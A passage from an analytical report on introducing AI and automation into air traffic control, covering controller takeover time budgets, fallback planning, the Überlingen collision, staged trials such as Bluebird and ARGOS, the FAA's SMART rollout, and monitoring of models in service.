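The difference between the columns may be exaggerated. Aircraft labels often overlapped when the screen came on, and controllers who found a conflict themselves may have pressed the key late, which would make them look faster. The 49% figure is more useful for planning. Even with the right pair highlighted, controllers needed more than 30 seconds in about half of cases. Most of these conflicts were still several minutes away, so some controllers may not have hurried.

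In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students on a simpler simulation. For half of the students, software resolved conflicts automatically, and for the others it only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths. In both groups the software missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group, but took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with them. In that time, two jets meeting head-on get more than 3 nautical miles closer.

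The students had a median of eight aircraft on the screen and software that failed one time in five, so they had much more reason to keep checking than controllers whose software fails once a year would have. The students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was above their own average, and a machine may well hand back traffic when the sector is busy.

In a 2012 NASA simulation, however, controllers worked five adjoining sectors at four levels of automation, and overall performance was best at the highest level, where software detected and resolved conflicts and alerted controllers to exceptional circumstances. This is compatible with slow takeovers, because failures make up only a small part of the traffic in most tests and so have little effect on overall performance. A provider needs both results to weigh the benefit of automation on ordinary days against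 the delay when it fails.

### A briefing from a machine

Controllers already take over traffic they haven't been directing whenever a shift changes. De Rooij and colleagues watched controllers at Maastricht, where the briefing takes no more than one or two minutes. It covers special conditions such as weather and active military areas, flights that need extra attention, and flights the outgoing controller has redirected to resolve a conflict. In American centres, the incoming controller studies the traffic before the briefing, and the outgoing controller checks the position again after giving up responsibility.

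A machine would have to convey the same things and some that a colleague can usually leave out:

- the conflicts that will arise if nobody gives another instruction, earliest first
- clearances that pilots have received but not yet carried out, and any without a readback
- instructions that the software was about to give, such as the rest of BAW123's climb
- agreements with neighbouring sectors that the traffic can no longer meet
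- the fault itself, and which data on the screen it may have affected

Software that has crashed can't produce this list, so a separate program should update and store it every few seconds. The third item is also hard to get from an agent that chooses one clearance at a time, because it has no plan to pass on. The list takes time to read. If an experienced controller needs a minute or two for a briefing that both people expected, designers should not assume that ten seconds is enough for an unexpected one.

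### A time budget

Suppose the machine stops while two aircraft at the same level are 40 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots. They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. They lose separation when they are 5 miles apart, so the controller has the time it takes them to close 35 miles, which is about 131 seconds. That is slightly more than the two minutes' warning that Maastricht's conflict alert gives.

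| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The radar picture updates | 6 | 125 |
| The controller notices the warning | 10 | 115 |
| The controller understands the conflict and chooses a turn | 30 | 85 |
| Radio call and readback | 10 | 75 |
| The pilot begins the turn | 10 | 65 |
| The turn takes effect | 51 | 14 |

The 30-second figure comes from the NASA experiment, where only about half of the clearances were that quick. The times for noticing and for the pilot's response are assumptions that a provider would replace with its own measurements.

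The last step follows from geometry. One aircraft turns 45 degrees with its wings banked at 25 degrees, which takes about 42 seconds at this speed. If the turn begins when the aircraft are D miles apart, the closest they come is approximately

closest distance = 0.383 · D − 2.16

D must be at least 18.7 miles for the aircraft to pass 5 miles apart, and they reach that distance 51 seconds before they would lose separation. A gentler turn of 30 degrees would have to begin 68 seconds before the loss of separation, so it is already too late for one in this example. A descent of 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes only 30 seconds, but the controller can use it only if the level below is free.

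The 14 seconds left over are a thin margin, since one misheard clearance uses most of them. If the controller needs a minute to understand the situation instead of 30 seconds, the turn begins at 14.4 miles and the aircraft pass a little over 3 miles apart.

### How much traffic the machine may hold

A controller can talk to only one pilot at a time. If each conflict takes 30 seconds to understand and 10 seconds on the radio, a second conflict has to wait 40 seconds and a third 80. The warning needed for the conflict in position k is therefore

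77 + 40 · k seconds

where the 77 seconds cover the radar update, noticing, the pilot's response and the turn. One conflict needs 117 seconds and three need 197. A two-minute warning is enough for one.

One way to apply this result is to calculate, at every radar update, which conflicts would arise if the machine stopped now, and to check that the controller could reach each in time. If not, the machine may not accept another aircraft until it has resolved some of those conflicts. This rule is better than a fixed limit on the number of aircraft, because twelve aircraft that will stay apart for ten minutes are easier to take over than two that are about to come into conflict. Adding two minutes for the briefing raises the time required to 197 + 40 · k seconds. With eight minutes before the earliest conflict, a controller could then deal with seven conflicts, provided no other pilot needed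 attention.

Ensured separation gives the controller far more time to take over, because the machine leaves no conflicts that would arise later. If it has cleared BAW123 only to level 290, below AEU666, the controller can take over without doing anything about that pair. The remaining deadlines come from the sector boundary, where aircraft must be transferred and be at their agreed levels. If an aircraft is 80 miles from the boundary, the controller has ten minutes.

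*ARGOS*, a set of slides from the Maastricht centre (MUAC), lists initial requirements that follow similar reasoning. Traffic must be free of conflicts, with a margin of 5 nautical miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The margin presumably grows because predictions become less certain. If the software met this requirement continuously and its predictions held, a controller would have at least eight minutes before the first loss of separation.

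### Überlingen and conflicting instructions

In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed the controller instead of their collision-avoidance system. By then it was too late for an orderly solution. The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the conflict alert. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not call to warn him.

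The controller told one crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision, and seven seconds later their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. The systems in the two aircraft had coordinated their instructions, but the controller's screen did not show those instructions. He repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The other crew reported their own descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take in the message.

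Procedures at the time were ambiguous about which instruction had priority. In 2003 ICAO made clear that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre directly affects.

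An AI agent that issues clearances needs to rank below both the collision-avoidance system and the controller. Pilots report collision-avoidance manoeuvres by voice, so an agent that communicates only by data link could assign an aircraft a new level during one. The agent needs either a way to detect the report or a controller who can block its messages with one action. Conflicting instructions can also arise when a controller overrides the agent. If the controller tells BAW123 by radio to turn left while the agent sends a text message telling it to turn right, the crew has to guess which instruction is current. The agent should stop directing an aircraft as soon as the controller starts, and resume only when the controller hands the aircraft back.

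### Planned fallback

A fallback plan begins with triggers that software or staff can measure, such as radar data more than 12 seconds old, an aircraft that isn't following its clearance, or an independent conflict check that disagrees with the agent. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* describes future automated handling of flights within a predefined scope, which ends where a situation becomes too complex for the automation. Some triggers should come well before that limit. If forecasters expect thunderstorms in half an hour, the controller can take aircraft back a few at a time and become familiar with the traffic before the first pilot asks to go around a cloud.

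Reducing the traffic takes longer than stopping the machine. Suppose a controller can handle 14 aircraft alone and 20 with the machine, and each aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector. The sector can then accept 100 aircraft an hour with the machine but only 70 without it. If the machine stops and a traffic restriction has no effect for 20 minutes, because the next aircraft are already on their way, another 33 enter at the old rate and the controller has about 20 at a time to handle alone during those 20 minutes.

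This weakens one of the main arguments for automation. De Rooij and colleagues note that automation could let the same number of staff work larger or busier sectors. A provider can safely use that extra capacity only if it can split the sector between two controllers within a few minutes, or if neighbouring centres can hold aircraft back. Someone must also have the authority to order the restriction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes supervisors who monitor traffic flow and emergencies above the level of individual sectors, and they are the obvious choice to hold that authority.

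Backup equipment helps with some failures. Frequentis is supplying Maastricht with a fallback working position that mirrors the main one, so controllers can keep handling heavy traffic when the main system fails. A familiar screen saves time, but it doesn't give controllers the traffic picture if software was making the decisions. Pham and colleagues recommend a manual override and a backup for the AI itself that uses a different algorithm or data source.

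### Keeping manual skill alive

According to de Rooij and colleagues, controllers reported that their skills had faded during the COVID-19 pandemic, when traffic was low. Automation could have the same effect even in a busy sector. European licensing rules require controllers to work a minimum number of hours to keep their authorisation for a sector. A provider that introduces an agent should state how many of those hours must be worked without it, because supervising it is not practice in controlling traffic.

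Live practice is best for ordinary traffic, and simulators are better for failures. An exercise could follow the experiment in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, which has eight minutes of high automation, eight of low automation and eight in which the automation malfunctions, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. For training, instructors should vary the order and timing, or controllers will learn to expect the failure in the seventeenth minute. They should also record how long each controller takes to notice, understand and speak, so that these times can replace the assumed figures in the time budget.

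BLADE, the version of Bluebird's twin that NATS uses to choose trainees, could support some of this practice. NATS first used it in its autumn 2025 assessments. Applicants work through realistic scenarios while NATS measures safety, efficiency and task completion. Recruiters can also assess skills such as situational awareness and communication. NATS expects to learn more about how well the assessment works once the first group finishes college and starts operational work.

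This use provides no evidence about keeping experienced controllers in practice, but the twin could replay a past afternoon in a controller's own sector and have an agent stop without warning. The exercise would need spoken radio, because a controller who can send six clearances by mouse learns little about the delay that uses up the time budget.

### A real barrier or someone to blame

People who count on human oversight have good evidence that humans rescue failing systems. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction, so software that follows prepared responses would have had none to follow. But the study counts only successful rescues, and the pilots, on board with the controls in front of them,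 were better placed than a controller looking up at many blue aircraft.

Critics reply that a supervisor who can't intervene in time is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Neogi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between authority and responsibility, where one party is allowed to act and another answers for the outcome. The Maastricht concept has this mismatch, because the controller remains responsible for every flight, including those the software directs. IFATCA rejects the distinction between human and technical failure, since people also design and build the technology. It sees the remaining question as "a matter of apportioning responsibility between humans".

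The time budget gives a way to decide between these positions in a particular case. If controllers in realistic tests take over within the time that the traffic allows, the assurance case can count oversight as a barrier. If they need 197 seconds and the alert gives them 120, it cannot, even though they have an override button.

The law already places much of the responsibility on organisations. The provider's safety assessment under Regulation 2017/373 has to cover how people work when something fails, so responsibility for an untested assumption about takeover times falls on the provider before the controller. The AI Act, which aviation rules will have to take into account, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, resist over-reliance, and override or stop it. European incident-reporting rules protect staff from being punished by their employer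 for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence, and national criminal law can still apply.

After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four managers of the air traffic provider Skyguide of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. The controller had given the fatal instruction, but managers had tolerated the practice of leaving one person alone at night. Software makers may also have to pay compensation. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation for harm caused by defects without proving negligence, if the product came onto the market after 9 December 2026.

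A court or an accident investigator would need to know who was directing each aircraft at every moment, when the controller received a warning, and what the screen showed. If the provider records all three, investigators can compare the time the controller had with the time assumed in the fallback plan.

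## Moving from shadow trials to live service

Simulator tests can measure how quickly controllers take over and how often they catch bad advice, but controllers may behave differently with real aircraft. A provider can check this at limited risk by introducing a tool in stages, each giving the tool more of the real work or more influence over that work.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
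|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | Whether the tool copes with real traffic patterns, including the worst days on record | Whether it copes with live data, or how controllers will use it |
| Simulation with controllers | Whether controllers catch bad advice and can take over in time | How they behave after months of routine use |
| Shadow trial | Whether the tool works on live data at live speed | How pilots and neighbouring controllers would have responded to its clearances |
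| Supervised use in one sector | How the tool changes the control of real traffic | Rare failures, or problems in other sectors |
| Wider service | Effects between sectors, and some rarer failures | Whether the tool will stay safe when traffic or software changes |

### Bluebird's trials on recorded traffic

Bluebird combined replay with simulation in trials that Karp and Iannotta describe in Aerospace America. The project's most advanced agent at the time controlled recorded traffic in the London Middle sector, between about 20,000 and 30,000 feet. Controllers directed recorded traffic in the London Upper sector above it and afterwards commented on the agent's performance.

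Having people in the upper sector makes the test more realistic. If the agent climbs BAW123 too late for it to reach its agreed level, a controller has to deal with the result and can object, whereas replayed aircraft can't react.

The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the project has not published how long the agent worked, how often it failed to ensure separation or how many coordinations it missed. The controllers' comments also exposed faults in the twin. Marc Thomas of NATS recalled controllers pointing out that aircraft would not have entered at a certain place, or that a sector had the wrong shape. Developers want to find such faults at this stage, but an agent's good results in a sector of the wrong shape can't count towards its safety argument.

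### Running beside the operations room

In Bluebird's planned shadow trial, an agent would receive live traffic data and send its clearances to simulated aircraft in the digital twin. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers at Swanwick, who direct the real aircraft. The data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection and end up in a commercial cloud service where the researchers work. Richard Cannon of NATS told Karp and Iannotta that there is "no way in" to the operations room through this connection.

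This connection prevents a crash of the research software, or a cyberattack on it, from affecting a controller's screen. But a tool that advises controllers needs a connection back into the operations room. The provider has to secure and test that connection separately, because the shadow trial never uses it.

Live data can reveal faults that don't appear in replay. Suppose an agent needs seven seconds to process each radar update in heavy traffic, while updates arrive every six. In replay, the twin can pause until the agent finishes, but in a shadow trial the agent falls steadily behind. After ten minutes, its traffic picture is almost a minute and a half old.

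The trial also has to last long enough to include difficult days. Eight weeks in spring would miss both winter storms and the summer peak. Eight weeks at 16 hours a day also give only about 900 hours. If no dangerous clearance occurs in that time, the 3/n rule supports a rate below one per 300 hours, and that bound is far too high for a tool that separates aircraft.

### Estimating what would have happened

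Live data cannot show what would have happened if BAW123 had made the agent's left turn instead of the controller's right turn. Developers can estimate this by branching the twin from the live picture:

1. At the moment of the decision, the twin copies every aircraft's position, speed, clearances and coordinations.
2. It simulates one future in which BAW123 turns left and another in which it turns right.
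3. It repeats this pair of simulations many times, varying the winds, climb rates and pilot delays from pair to pair but keeping them the same within each pair.
4. A program counts how often each turn fails to ensure separation.
5. Developers compare the simulated right turns with what the real aircraft did.

If the agent's turn fails in a of N pairs and the controller's turn fails in c, then

estimated extra risk from the agent's turn = (a − c) / N

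With 30 failures against 10 for the other turn in 1,000 pairs, the agent's turn adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate. Both turns in a pair are simulated under the same conditions, so a favourable wind can't help only one of them. Some of the twin's errors also cancel out, such as a small error in the speed of both aircraft. An error that affects only the agent's turn does not cancel, so the estimate is least reliable when the agent makes a choice that controllers rarely make.

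The fifth step tests the twin. The real aircraft should fall outside the twin's 95% range for the controller's turn in only about one in 20 decisions. If it falls outside that range in one in five, developers have little reason to trust the twin's estimate for the other turn.

They also have to choose how long each branch lasts. A ten-minute branch stays close to the real traffic, but the next one starts from traffic that the controller has arranged. If the agent tends to leave difficult conflicts for later, the controller will resolve them before the agent has to, and the agent will look better than it is. In a two-hour branch, the agent has to handle the consequences of its own decisions, but its traffic may eventually differ so much from the real traffic that aircraft in neighbouring sectors are following clearances that no longer make sense.

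Short branches are therefore better for judging individual clearances, and long ones for checking whether the agent gradually makes the traffic harder to manage. Both leave out people's reactions, such as a pilot refusing a left turn because of a thunderstorm or the next sector's controller rejecting a new exit level. Developers can have people play these parts, but that means running a simulation with controllers again.

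### Has Bluebird's live trial taken place?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the live trial planned for that year had taken place. NATS expected to have the hardware and software for the data connection ready by Easter 2025, but in January 2026 Bluebird's researchers wrote that the twin's ability to use live data was still under development. When NATS announced two awards for the project in March, it described Bluebird as a research partnership and did not mention a live trial. The trial may have happened since then without an announcement, or it may be late.

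A successful trial would not have led directly to an agent controlling aircraft. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate". After the trial, the project plans to explore more realistic uses for the short and medium term. Thomas suggested decision support for controllers and traffic forecasts made hours, days or even weeks ahead. He also hoped that work on autonomous agents would prompt regulators to consider higher levels of automation.

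### From one sector to many

EUROCONTROL's ARGOS could become the first major test of supervised use, because the Maastricht centre wants it to carry out some solutions itself. The latest public evidence of its status is the July 2026 programming contract, which was still for a prototype. ARGOS does not appear to have issued a clearance to a real aircraft, so providers cannot yet learn from it.

A cautious provider would start with an advisory version in one sector, during quiet hours and with a second controller watching. It could then raise the permitted traffic in steps, for example from six aircraft to ten and then 14. Each step needs its own evidence, because a controller with six aircraft has time to check every proposal but may not with more.

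The provider could also choose at random on which days controllers use the tool. Suppose a six-month trial gives about 1,450 hours with the tool and the same number without it. If controllers fail to ensure separation four times per 100 hours without the tool and twice with it, the provider can expect about 58 failures without it and 29 with it. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. But if losses of separation occur once in 10,000 hours, the provider will probably see none in either group, and the trial will show little about them. The days without the tool would also keep controllers in practice at working without it.

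Each additional sector needs its own safety assessment, since routes, traffic and staffing differ. Wider service can also create problems that a trial in one sector can't reveal. For example, if two neighbouring sectors both expect a busy hour, the western sector's tool might propose sending flights east while the eastern sector's tool proposes sending flights west. Either proposal might work alone, but together they move the congestion around and give both controllers extra coordination work.

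### SMART in the United States

The main live case of 2026 is the FAA's SMART, a planning tool that does not separate aircraft. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed the capacity of the airspace or an airport, and recommends schedule changes. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the first planned use was to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather. The FAA later wants to coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure.

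Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and send recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

*Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that controllers can choose to heed or ignore the system's recommendations. However, if a manager has already accepted a change of route, a controller may simply receive the extra aircraft. Lawmakers have asked the FAA whether controllers can still override a recommendation at that point and how the agency records their decisions.

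#### A quick expansion

The FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026 and introduced SMART at Washington's three main airports on 21 September. Days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, due to end on 20 December, but it extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days in.

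No report on testing or safety assessment before the launch appears to be public. The FAA may have done this work without publishing it. But the Washington trial was a limited test of a tool meant to help with bad weather, because 50 days in autumn include little of the summer thunderstorm season and hardly any snow.

#### Objections and replies

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer called for its suspension. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of his worries, but a week later he joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, how SMART performs with degraded data, and what would count as success in the evaluation. They also asked whether the government treats SMART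 as high-impact AI, a classification that, under a White House budget office memorandum, requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training.

On 13 October, twenty-three Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) quotes their fear that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem of generative models, and Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI". The FAA could largely settle whether hallucination is a risk by publishing which models SMART uses, although a conventional forecast can also be wrong.

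The committee members also wrote that frontline staff apparently had little or no input into the design and received limited training (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). Other critics told NPR that SMART won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). They were objecting more to the FAA's priorities than to the tool's safety.

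The FAA and Duffy mainly reply that SMART only advises and that controllers remain in charge. This rules out the most direct danger, but a bad recommendation can still overload a controller. Suppose SMART predicts that a storm will block a western route, and managers move 12 flights to an eastern sector. If the storm moves east instead, that sector's controller will have 12 extra aircraft just as pilots start asking to fly around it.

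Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Air Space Intelligence also denied that SMART, its other products or its integration with FAA systems had caused the failure. The explanation is plausible and no public evidence contradicts it, but it does not answer the questions about testing.

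Twenty-four House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" on 24 November and asked for its validation data by 30 November. They also cited reports of possible reprisals against staff who had questioned the rapid rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. No answer appears to have become public by early December.

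#### Results so far

The FAA says SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons. The published figures don't show how many recommendations managers rejected, whether other flights were delayed, or what the FAA compared the rerouted flights with. They suggest that SMART can find useful reroutes but include no measure of safety, such as how often a sector received more traffic than planned.

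### Deciding in advance when to stop

A provider can avoid disputes about whether a trial succeeded by publishing the success criteria beforehand. The example clearance tool might have the following criteria, with invented figures. A "dangerous proposal" is one that fails to ensure separation.

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Developers have frozen the model and set aside the test days | More than one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous |
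| Simulation with controllers | The tool has handled 30,000 recorded conflicts without a dangerous proposal | Controllers follow more than 10% of seeded errors |
| Shadow trial | The live feed has delivered 99.9% of updates on time for two weeks | Two dangerous proposals occur in a week, or the tool falls behind the live traffic |
| Supervised use | The shadow trial has covered storms and peak weeks, and the authority has approved the change | Two dangerous proposals occur in a week, or a controller can't take over in time |
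| Wider service | Over six months, controllers failed to ensure separation no more often with the tool than without it | The failure rate in any sector rises clearly above its earlier level |

The provider should calculate how often chance alone would trigger each stopping rule. One such rule might stop the trial if the tool makes two or more dangerous proposals in a week. At 20 proposals an hour for 16 hours a day, the tool makes 2,240 a week. If it exactly meets a target of one dangerous proposal in 10,000, the chance of triggering the rule is about 2% in a given week and about 43% over 26 weeks. A tool ten times safer would have less than a 1% chance of triggering it over 26 weeks. A tool ten times more dangerous would have about a two in three chance of triggering it in the first week. The rule therefore favours tools that are much safer than their target, which is reasonable for a first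 trial.

Even one dangerous proposal calls for an investigation, and its cause may justify stopping the tool at once. If a wrong wind forecast led the tool to make the proposal and its independent conflict check to miss the danger, the check could miss the next dangerous proposal too. The supervisor on duty needs the authority to stop the tool without asking the project's managers, who may have promised a launch date. When the tool is stopped, controllers follow the fallback procedures they have practised.

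### Monitoring the tool in service

The software should record how often conditions fall outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions its makers designed it to handle. If this happened during 3% of the shadow trial but 9% of the first summer in service, either the traffic has changed or the trial missed the busiest periods. Either way, controllers are losing the tool's help three times as often as planned.

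A faulty feed can keep sending the same old position with a new time stamp, so checking that messages arrive is not enough to detect stale data. Aircraft move between radar updates, so software can raise a warning if a reported position stays the same. Tools with many inputs also need to work when some are missing. If each of 200 streams failed independently 0.1% of the time, at least one would be missing about 18% of the time.

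Drift is harder to notice because each day's change may be small. One remedy is a cumulative sum, which adds up errors above an allowance:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k)

Here x is the day's average error and k is the allowance. Suppose the tool's average error in predicting climb times is normally zero, with a daily standard deviation of five seconds. An airline then changes its procedure, and the average error rises to eight seconds. With k set to four and an alarm when S exceeds 20, the software detects the change after about six days on average. An alarm triggered by any single day's average error above 15 seconds would take about 12 days to detect the change and would give more false alarms.

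Override rates need careful interpretation. If controllers used to reject 10% of proposals and now reject 2%, the tool may have improved, or controllers may have stopped checking. A fall in response time from five seconds to one suggests less checking. Instructors can determine which explanation is right by reviewing a sample of accepted proposals. A sudden rise in rejections is also informative, especially if controllers can record a reason with one click.

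Incident reports cover problems that nobody thought to measure. Each report should link to the model version, the inputs and what the controller saw on the screen. Staff will report fewer problems if they fear punishment, so the allegations of retaliation over SMART matter for safety even though they remain unproven.

### When a model changes

Under the European rules, a retrained model is a change to the functional system, so the provider has to assess it before use. The provider also has to assess some changes that leave the model untouched. The amount of new evidence needed can depend on what has changed.

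| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | All tests, followed by a shadow run beside the old version |
| Retraining to correct a fault | The same, plus many variations of the incident |
| A new data feed with the same model | Connection tests, and the model's tests with the new feed |
| New sector boundaries with the same model | A check of the design domain, and replay in the new sector |
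| A new task or more authority | Every stage, starting with replay |

A new version can perform better on average and still be unsafe, because it can introduce new errors. Suppose the old version makes 10 dangerous proposals in a large test and the new one makes 7. The new version may have corrected 8 of the old errors and added 5 new ones. Controllers have learned where the old version tends to fail, but they have no experience of the 5 new errors. Developers should examine every case where the two versions differ, and keep the old version ready in case they need to revert to it.

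A model retrained on data from live service can also learn to repeat its own mistakes. If controllers accept 90% of its proposals, most of the new training examples are clearances that the model suggested, including bad ones that nobody noticed. Developers need to record where each clearance came from and have instructors review accepted proposals before using them for training.

The FAA may soon have to consider whether to reassess SMART. If it moves from using the tool to reschedule cancelled flights to using it to coordinate trajectories before departure, results from the first use would not show that the second is safe, even if the underlying models stayed the same.
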